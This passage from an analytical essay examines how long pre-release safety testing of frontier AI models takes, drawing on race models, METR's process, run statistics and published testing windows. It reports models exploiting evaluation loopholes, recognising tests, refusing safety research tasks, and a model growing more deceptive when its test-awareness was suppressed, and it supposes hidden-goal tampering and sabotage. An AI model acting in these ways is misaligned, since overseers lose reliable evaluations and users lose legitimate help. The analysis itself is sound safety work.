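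The winner's curse may also explain some of the transport overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues could study only completed projects, and a proposal with an overestimated cost was probably less likely to be built.

### A race in which teams cut safety knowingly

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

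Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so cutting safety helps less.

The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one where teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

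*s* × *e* / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, teams choose full safety when there are two of them, but a safety level of 0.4 when there are five, which means a 60% risk of disaster.

The next table gives the risk of disaster for the same values of μ and *e* when teams know more.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
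|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble with safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, so a close race is dangerous. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs now publish their benchmark scores next to their rivals', so the case where all capabilities are public may describe them better.

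More rivals usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model has one race with one winner, while real labs release many models, and a lab that loses one round can try again in the next. That probably makes real labs less desperate to win. But the winner in the model suffers as much from a disaster as everyone else, while much of the harm a real lab causes can fall on outsiders, which makes cutting safety more tempting.

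More importantly, each team in the model knows exactly how much safety it is giving up. Suppose instead that every team's precautions provide only three quarters of the safety it expects. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams would still choose what they think is full safety, and the risk would be 25% instead of zero. All of that risk comes from misjudgement, so better estimates would remove it. With five teams, the risk would rise from 60% to 70%. Better estimates would remove only the added ten points, because the teams knowingly accepted the other 60%.

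A chief executive who hears that testing needs 25 days and allows 10 is accepting less safety. If a manager instead says it needs 12 days, a chief executive who allows 12 may sincerely think the testing will be complete.

### Who in a lab gains from a low figure?

Testers usually have little to gain by giving their manager a low estimate. They have to do the work in whatever time they get, and people may blame them if they miss something dangerous, so they have more reason to ask for too much time than too little.

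The exception is testers who compete for the chance to test. External evaluators depend on labs for access, and an evaluator that asks for 30 days may worry that the lab will prefer one that asks for ten. Cities competing for federal grants are in a similar position. An internal team that needs computing power might also make a small request first and add to it later, which transport researchers call "salami tactics".

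A manager probably gains most from a low estimate for safety testing when taking a launch plan to the chief executive. The manager may be competing with other teams for a place in the schedule, and the low estimate is unlikely to cause trouble later. Testers can finish on time by dropping half their tests, whereas builders can't leave out half a tunnel, so an understated construction cost eventually appears as an overrun.

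But if the chief executive also wants an early launch, the manager doesn't need to deceive anyone and can ask the testers for a plan that fits into ten days. The chief executive may still find a low written estimate useful as an excuse. The politician in Wachs's interviews got the project built, but it cost more and carried fewer passengers than the published forecasts. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues recount that the politician then told the press that the forecasting staff seemed to have made a big mistake.

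Managers might also understate to testers how much time they have. Some forecasters told Wachs that they kept cost estimates low to save public money, since a generous budget encourages contractors to waste it. A manager who privately allows 15 days might tell testers they have 10, because elicitation can fill any amount of time. The motive may be good, but testers would drop slow tests that they had time to run.

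When a lab addresses the public, it gains from understating how much testing its model needed. It has little reason to understate how long it tested, because reporting a lot of testing makes it look better.

In 1987 Eurotunnel, the private company that owns the Channel Tunnel, told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl point out that the company's cost estimate was a best case, which investors could easily mistake for an average. A system card that doesn't mention the tests that were dropped can mislead readers in a similar way.

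A lab that opposes a law on mandatory testing has an incentive to exaggerate how long the tests would take, so outsiders shouldn't assume that a lab's misleading estimates are always too low.

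## How much time does safety testing need, and what is lost with less?

We can't judge whether ten days is too short without knowing how long the work takes, and few testers have published that figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is one of the better public accounts, though it covers only one kind of evaluation. METR gives an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long a human expert takes to finish it. It then estimates the length at which the agent fails half the time.

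METR's testing process typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR first sets up access to the model, which for an unreleased model includes debugging an unfamiliar connection. Its staff then try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next they launch six runs on each of the real tasks, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take about a day, but often the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart some of them. Software and staff then look for runs in which the model cheated, and several people check the suspicious ones.

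If testing takes ten working days, including one day of runs, infinitely fast computers would save only a tenth of the time. If it takes five days, including the same day of runs, they would save a fifth.

The labs' main argument for shorter testing windows is that automation makes testing faster. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it argued that a growing set of automated evaluations could keep up with more frequent releases, while expert-led studies checked that the automated ones measured the right thing. Automation speeds up much of the testing, but not every stage.

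| Stage | What sets its length | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Building or adapting tests | Designing hard tasks and timing people on them | More staff, and an early start |
| Elicitation | How sure the testers want to be | Computing power and automation, up to a point |
| Long agent tasks | The longest single run | Computing power, down to the length of that run |
| Human trials | Recruiting, taking part and grading | Early recruitment, and more places per session |
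| Repairs and reruns | How many faults turn up, and how late | Automation and spare computing power |
| Interpretation | Ambiguous results | Better information from the lab |
| Fixing what testers found | What they found | Ready-made safeguards, or a stricter filter |

### Building tests

Testers can run an existing test quickly, but if a new model does very well on it, the test no longer shows how capable the model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set it hoped would give a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the model did too well to establish one. METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find a bound by testing alone, and that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

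Hard test tasks take a long time to build. METR gauges the difficulty of most of its tasks by paying skilled professionals to attempt them. Timing even one expert on a 40-hour task takes a working week, however many staff METR has. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

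AI models don't yet replace the people who design tests, but they might before long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of work, while a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar".

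This stage is also the easiest to fix, because labs can do much of the building before the model exists. A lab that pays for new tests between releases can give testers less time and lose little. This works less well when a model has an ability nobody prepared for, which is when testing matters most.

### Elicitation

More computing power shortens elicitation when testers can try many things at once. With enough machines, a team can test 20 scaffolds in the half day it takes to test one. But the result of one attempt often suggests the next. Ten changes in a row, each with a half-day test, take five days however many machines the team has. An AI agent that proposes and tests changes overnight would help, and testers probably already use such agents.

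Deeper access can save time too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) get a more reliable upper bound on what it can do than testers who depend on finding the right prompt.

Cutting back on elicitation is riskier than cutting the number of runs. Fewer runs make a score less precise, but it is about as likely to be too high as too low. With less elicitation, the score tends to be too low, because testers can easily miss an ability the model has but can hardly bring out one it lacks. The score alone doesn't show that it is too low.

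### Long runs, repairs and reruns

Extra machines can't make a six-hour task finish in less than six hours. This is a minor problem if everything works the first time, but if a fault appears only in the fifth hour, someone has to diagnose it and start again. If an agent needs three days for a task and testers have to restart it twice because of faults that appear near the end, the task takes about nine days. That is nearly all of a ten-day testing period, even with unlimited computing power.

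Testers can reduce the damage by saving an agent's progress and checking each task on an older model first. But they can't foresee every fault, because a stronger model may reach parts of a task that no earlier model reached.

Stronger models also need more checking. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. A model that finds the answer key gets a high score without showing the ability being tested. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag such runs, which people then review. If a deadline cuts the review short, testers may report an ability the model doesn't have, or fail to notice that it behaved well only because it recognised a test.

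### Trials with people

Automation helps least with uplift trials, because testers have to watch novices try a task with the model's help. Anthropic ran two such trials in biology for Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives some idea of the time each participant needs, although it studied AI research rather than novices in biology. It randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The eight hours counted only active human time, so each attempt may have taken longer from start to finish.

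The number of participants matters more. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a protocol with only the internet, and testers want an 80% chance of noticing if a model raises this to 30%. At the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59

The first trial needs 118 people in total. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, the testers would need a second trial with about 196 people in each group, or 392 in total. If a laboratory has room for 40 people at a time and each person needs a week, the first trial takes three weeks and the second takes ten.

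More laboratory space would shorten both trials. The lab can also save time by recruiting people before the model is ready or running the trial on an earlier checkpoint. It may be tempted to run a smaller trial instead, but with 20 people in each group, the testers would detect the rise from 10% to 30% only a little more than a third of the time. They would usually report "no significant difference", which a reader could easily take as reassurance.

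Trials also need redesigning. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers now use AI agents to work on several tasks at once, which complicates studies of how long each task takes.

### Interpretation and fixes

After a test, testers have to interpret the results, some of which can't be scored without human judgement. For example, METR (2026) gave Mythos 5.1 a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it.

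More time doesn't always settle what a result means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about how to combine it. In September, before finishing that assessment, METR (2026) had concluded from a more limited evaluation that Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. METR now refers readers to the later assessment for a broader understanding, because it drew on much more internal information. A lab that wants quick and well-founded conclusions can therefore help by giving testers more information.

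How long the fixes take depends on what the testers find. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, describes a typical assessment as having two stages, one for capabilities and one for safeguards. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer that finds the risks unacceptable adds safeguards and then assesses the risks again, although it can reuse any earlier work that still applies (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). A developer whose launch plan allows time for only one round of testing is therefore assuming that the first round will go well.

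Anthropic has found a reasonable way to save time on safety work. When it released Opus 5.5, it temporarily set its filters against hacking to block more than necessary while staff worked on reducing false alarms. It had done much the same with Fable 5.1, and acknowledged that the filters would block some harmless requests. The unfinished work inconveniences users, but the public is no less safe, provided the filters hold up against attack. This approach only works for dangers that a filter can catch. A model that quietly sabotages its user's work, for example, would need a different remedy.

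### How many runs are enough?

For rare failures, the number of runs matters more than the number of days. Suppose testers run a model *n* times and never see it do something very harmful. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

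(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If testers see a single failure, they need about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

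The next table compares a short prompt with a six-hour agent task. The prices are invented, but the contrast would remain even if they were very different.

| | Short prompt | Six-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 10 seconds | 6 hours |
| 30,000 runs, one at a time | 3.5 days | 20.5 years |
| Simultaneous runs needed to finish in ten days | 1 | 750 |
| Cost per run | $0.01 | $50 |
| Total cost | $300 | $1.5 million |

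The labs are right that automation makes a short window adequate for testing with short prompts. A lab with enough computing power could also finish tests on long tasks within ten days, so the limit is how much it is willing to spend, not how much time it has. An external evaluator with a usage cap can't use more computing power to finish sooner.

Testers who do fewer runs still learn something, but they are more likely to miss faults. The next table shows this for a fault that appears once in 1,000 runs.

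| Runs | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These figures assume independent runs, which repeated attempts at the same task are not. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, two thirds of the variation in its results would come from which task it had, and only one third from luck. Six runs on each task would then need a correction of

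1 + (6 − 1) × ⅔ ≈ 4.3

so 1,000 runs would be about as informative about the average success rate as 230 runs on 230 different tasks. Rare failures can be worse. At six runs per task, 1,000 runs cover only about 167 tasks. If the model always behaves the same way on the same task, 1,000 clean runs show only that it fails on fewer than 3 / 167, or 1.8%, of tasks like these. The remedy is to build more tasks, which is the slow stage.

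This is one reason results from long tasks are imprecise even after a full evaluation. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of tasks that take an expert 162 minutes, but the plausible range was 75 to 350 minutes.

Deeper access to a model can sometimes replace thousands of test runs. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word can estimate its behaviour directly instead of sampling many outputs. If the dangerous output is a single word with a probability of 1 in 10,000, one query can reveal that probability. This works less well for agents, because a six-hour task can go wrong in a huge number of ways.

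The rule of three also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, so we learn little from 30,000 ordinary prompts about whether a determined person can get past the safeguards. If a model detects when it is being tested and behaves better then, more runs of the same kind won't help.

### Where does the 20-day norm come from?

The Code of Practice commits its signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is weaker than a fixed minimum, although Charnock and colleagues at one point describe it as a requirement. The 20 days cover only the evaluations, so fixing any problems the testers find would take additional time.

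The norm applies to the full assessment before a model goes on the market. During development, signatories can use lighter automated checks that don't have to meet the same standard. They can also skip external evaluators if a model is similar to, or safer than, one they have already assessed. The Code therefore already reflects part of the automation argument by allowing quick tests for routine monitoring but calling for slower ones before release.

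Another standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, these include enough technical access to assess the particular features being evaluated.

Charnock and colleagues think that testers with one to three weeks can use basic prompts, public benchmarks and shared tools to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of whether the model is near a dangerous level. The researchers think these testers usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build scaffolds suited to the model or rerun tests that failed, but that testers with 20 business days or more can do all of this and repeat tests often enough to get reliable statistics.

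METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5. It used five tasks for its capability tests and called the evaluation preliminary. The limited time may explain the small number of tasks, but so may the shortage of sufficiently hard ones.

Longer testing windows also have drawbacks. Lab staff have to support the testers for longer, and the release may be delayed. Charnock and colleagues add that the model may change in the meantime, though the testers could repeat a few key tests on the final version.

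The Code gives no study or calculation to justify 20 days rather than 15 or 30. Its chairs describe "difficult trade-offs" and several rounds of drafting with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts, so the figure looks like an informed compromise. Charnock and colleagues mostly defend it by describing what testers can do with more time. They assume that the number of testers stays the same, so we can't tell from their comparison whether four people could do in ten days what two people do in 20.

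METR's account of its own process offers some independent support. One to two weeks is five to ten business days, so a window of 20 business days would leave 10 to 15 for adapting tests, further elicitation and interpretation. The window seems reasonable for a major new model, too long for a minor update if good tests already exist, and too short for a large trial with novices unless recruitment starts early.

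Testers could easily collect better evidence by recording the day on which they made each important finding. If they rarely found anything new after the tenth day, 20 days would look longer than necessary, but if they were still finding serious problems on the 20th, it would look too short. No lab or evaluator seems to have published such a record.

### What deadlines do in other fields

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for deciding whether to approve new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that the agency approved many drugs shortly before these dates, and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawals from the market and new warnings of the most serious kind.

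The FDA disputed the analysis, and the researchers had to publish a correction to their data. Withdrawals are rare, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the result substantially. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The link is therefore fairly credible, though its size is uncertain.

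The cause is less clear. Reviewers may have rushed, or difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. If difficulty is the cause, drugs approved after the deadline should have at least as many problems as those approved just before it, so comparing the two groups can help distinguish the explanations.

There is no such comparison for AI. The FDA can miss a target date and keep reviewing, but pre-launch testing has to end by the launch, so every model is a "just before the deadline" case. The FDA also reviews evidence that others have already collected, while AI testers have to produce the evidence in the same few days, which probably makes a short deadline more harmful. On the other hand, a lab can tighten a filter within hours of discovering a problem, whereas a drug company can't alter pills that patients have already taken.

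Software engineering is closer to AI testing in the kind of work people do. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2020) reviewed 102 papers for *Time pressure in software engineering* and found that most of the better studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under pressure. If AI testers respond the same way, testers given half the time would lose less than half of the results, because they would work faster and drop the least useful tests first. But their results would be less reliable.

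If a rushed tester misses a dangerous ability, the report looks the same as it would if the model didn't have that ability. The lab may then conclude that the short testing period was long enough. A rushed programmer's mistakes, by contrast, are often discovered when the software fails.

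## How long have testers been given?

A rushed test can look as clean as a thorough one, so outsiders who suspect that labs hurry their testers have to look at how long the testers were given. Since late 2024, most of the published windows for outside testers have lasted between three working days and three weeks. They haven't kept getting longer as models became more capable, which suggests that something other than the amount of work determines their length. It is much less clear whether rivals' launches shorten them.

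### From six months to a few days

The best-known account of testers being given less time appeared in the Financial Times on 11 April 2025, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the story, by Cristina Criddle. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate its newest models, when they once had several months. Some testers had less than a week to check o3, a model built for complex reasoning that OpenAI hoped to release as early as the following week. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023, had six months.

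The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google, xAI and others. One person who was testing o3 said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important, and called the new pace "reckless". Outsiders rarely get such direct testimony about why a schedule is short. But this testimony comes from people unhappy enough to talk to a newspaper, and testers may know their deadline better than the reasons for it.

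Someone who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is the closest thing to a public record of when testers make important discoveries, although it is one person's memory of one model. Testers today probably have better ready-made tests and might find the same capabilities sooner, but if they don't, testers given only a week would miss them.

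OpenAI had committed to building customised versions of its models to see how badly people could misuse them, for example to make a virus more transmissible. This means collecting specialised data, such as virology texts, and fine-tuning the model on it, which also takes outside experts, engineers and computing power. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model, and had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score if fine-tuned. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result only for GPT-4o.

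Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the company for setting a high standard but said the public deserved to know if it wasn't following through. He added that without these tests, AI companies might be underestimating the worst risks of their models.

OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints that it later improved. A former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one you evaluated.

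OpenAI answered most of these points. It said that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations, that there was no agreed method for fine-tuning, and that its own methods were the best it could do and were disclosed in its reports. It also said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

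OpenAI and its critics agreed that testing windows had shrunk but disagreed about whether the testing had got worse. Automation is a reasonable defence for tests that use short prompts. The reply about fine-tuning is weaker. The lack of an agreed recipe may explain why labs use different methods, but not why OpenAI applied its own method to an older model.

Other articles repeated the story, including Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, but they relied on the same eight people, so they don't independently confirm it. Some also made stronger claims than the original. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* turned the complaint about fine-tuning into a claim that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested for risks such as biological weapons.

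### The windows on record

The table gives figures for particular models, to check the contrast between months and days. All but the last two rows follow a list by the blogger miclchen, who compiled it from system cards and evaluators' reports, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and spot-checking the results. The last two rows come from METR's own reports. Dashes mark gaps that the published dates in these sources don't settle.

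| Model and launch | Tester | Time with the model | From results to launch | First published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch | – | OpenAI |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | – | Google DeepMind |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | About 2.5 months before launch | Testing continued after launch | OpenAI |
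| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | 3 days | METR |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 3 days | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | – | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | – | OpenAI; METR |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 6 days | METR |
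| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Less than a week | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | – | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 3 or 4 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | – | Anthropic |
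| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | At most 12 days | No formal assessment | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | METR | 10 business days | – | METR |

The early figures probably give the length of the whole testing campaign, not how long each tester had access. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched the model in March 2023, but it didn't say how long any of them had access. Someone who joined in December would have had about three months, rather than the six months reported in the Financial Times. The two and a half months for GPT-4o were a period in which experts tried a series of snapshots.

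Comparing a whole campaign with one evaluator's window makes the fall in testing time look steeper than it was. METR's evaluation of GPT-5, for example, took three weeks, but Microsoft's AI Red Team also spent "several weeks" on the model, with more than 70 experts. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so its team isn't independent, but its work would count towards the length of the campaign.

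METR's testing windows are easier to compare, and they didn't steadily shrink. Seven months before the Financial Times story, METR had only 6 days with one o1 model and 12 with the other. It later had more time with o3, the model in the story, than with GPT-4.5 or o1. The story's sources may still have been right that some testers had less than a week, since testers of the same model often get different amounts of time.

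Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days, but METR wrote that it took three weeks, perhaps because METR included time for preparation or writing. Ten business days is two calendar weeks, while a "one-week window" might contain five working days or seven. A team that gets a model on a Friday evening may also lose the first two days to the weekend.

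The larger problem is that, for many models, labs and testers don't publish how long the testers had. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, lists the versions of the model METR could use and the documents it received, but not the number of days it had. The table also leaves out some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

Testers also aren't entirely free to describe their working conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. A tester that signs such an agreement and hopes for access to the next model may well not mention a short deadline. If so, the published testing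 windows are probably longer than typical, although a tester could also publish a short window to explain why its results are limited.

Since the 2024 models, no testing window of precisely known length has reached the 20 business days in the European Union's Code of Practice. METR came closest with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, or 17 business days counting both dates.

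### Three working days with Claude Opus 4.6

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the shortest testing window in the table. It tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 over three working days to find out whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a lab used it internally.

In three days, the institute produced some specific results, which Anthropic published in the system card. It found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with 26% of the safety research tasks, down from 60% for the older Opus 4.5. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0%. But when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which one was a test, it picked correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5.

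The last two results make the first one harder to trust, as the institute acknowledged. It also wrote that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident that it wouldn't be caught. More days of testing would have helped mainly by allowing the institute to try more scenarios and look for rare behaviour.

The three days cover only this investigation. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, between them also looked at dangerous weapons, hacking and Anthropic's safeguards, so the British team may have had the model for more than three days.

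The American center had one week for biology and one for hacking. In the hacking week, it tested the model on hundreds of challenges and had it assist specialists with real tasks. This work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in published and commercial software. A team that has its challenges ready can therefore learn a lot in a week, at least about what a model can do.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other misaligned behaviour, an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on the following Monday. The launch was on 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days before it. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it actually had less time than those dates suggest, though Anthropic doesn't mention this in the card.

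Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included statements that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo therefore believed it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It decided not to give a formal assessment, and agreed on a statement with Anthropic that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

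This is one of the few public cases in which testers plainly thought the work needed more time than they had before a launch. Apollo gave no number of days, so we can't say how much more. Anthropic went ahead with the launch without Apollo's assessment, though it had its own alignment tests and the British results to rely on, and said it remained interested in further testing with Apollo.

Apollo also helped readers by declining. It could truthfully have written that it found no egregious misalignment, and many people would have taken that to mean the model had passed.

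The two outside teams' findings also seemed to conflict, and nobody had time to find out why before the launch. Apollo saw high levels of talk about being evaluated, while the British institute saw less than in earlier models. The teams may have used different snapshots or less realistic scenarios, or just disagreed about what counts as high. A few more days of work on each other's scenarios might have settled the question.

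### Time pressure inside Anthropic

Anthropic's own staff were in a hurry too. In a short section of the Opus 4.6 card on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", the company reports that staff used the model to debug its own tests. If the model had hidden goals, it could have tampered with the software that measured it. Anthropic thought this unlikely to be a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals. But it expects the problem to grow, because teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

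The reasoning is slightly circular, because some of the evidence that the model had no hidden goals presumably came from tests it had helped repair. A team with more time could have had people or an older model check the repairs.

According to the card, Anthropic also skipped three of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, because of "infrastructural and timing constraints". The omission hardly matters in itself, since the model solved nearly all of the rest, but it is a small example of a list of tests getting shorter. The quoted phrase may refer to how long those challenges take to run.

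In a virology trial, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and counted critical failures, out of a possible 18. Fewer failures indicate a more dangerous model. The experts didn't have the same amount of time with each model.

| Model | Days for the task | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
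| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Across the three models, the more days testers had, the fewer failures there were, and Anthropic acknowledges that the differences in time may explain some of the gap between Opus 4.6 and the older Opus 4.5. With only three models, we can't separate the effect of time from the possibility that Opus 4.6 was less dangerous, as the failures alone would suggest. All three results were far above Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 failures, so an extra day would probably not have changed the conclusion. It might for a model closer to the threshold, and a lab that shortened such a trial to save a day would tend to get a more reassuring result. Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic chose three days for that reason.

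Anthropic disclosed that it held a 24-hour alignment review of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't release to the public, before letting staff use an early version widely. It was the company's first review of this kind. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

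The 24-hour review is an improvement on earlier releases, which apparently had no such waiting period. But it is too short for most of the slower tests, so it could catch only problems that showed up quickly. Anthropic found some problems in its own safety processes after it had started using the model. Late in the evaluation, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

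Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Even then, the company wasn't confident that it had found every problem of this kind.

Anthropic gave the AI model Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Claude Opus 4.7 card to review. According to All Things How, the model's comments included a warning that the assessment was "assembled under time pressure". The comments also covered open questions about how Opus 4.7 behaves when it recognises a test, and the fact that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed with the comments.

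The model's remark about the work schedule is worth taking seriously because Anthropic agreed with it. A language model's opinion on this would normally be poor evidence, although this one reportedly had access to internal discussions about the assessment. One substantial open question concerned how the model behaved when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. It became more deceptive, and by a larger margin than earlier models had. Anthropic said that this needed further work, and released the model before fully resolving it.

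A lab can sensibly spend less time evaluating a modest update, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 not substantially different from Opus 4.6 on any of the main risks. But the evaluation of Opus 4.6 was also rushed. If each model gets only a light check because it resembles the last one, a gap in the first assessment can persist through several releases.

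Anthropic also deserves credit for these admissions, and they don't show that it hurries more than other labs. A company that wrote nothing about time pressure would look better in this comparison whether or not its testers had enough time.

### Did windows grow with capability?

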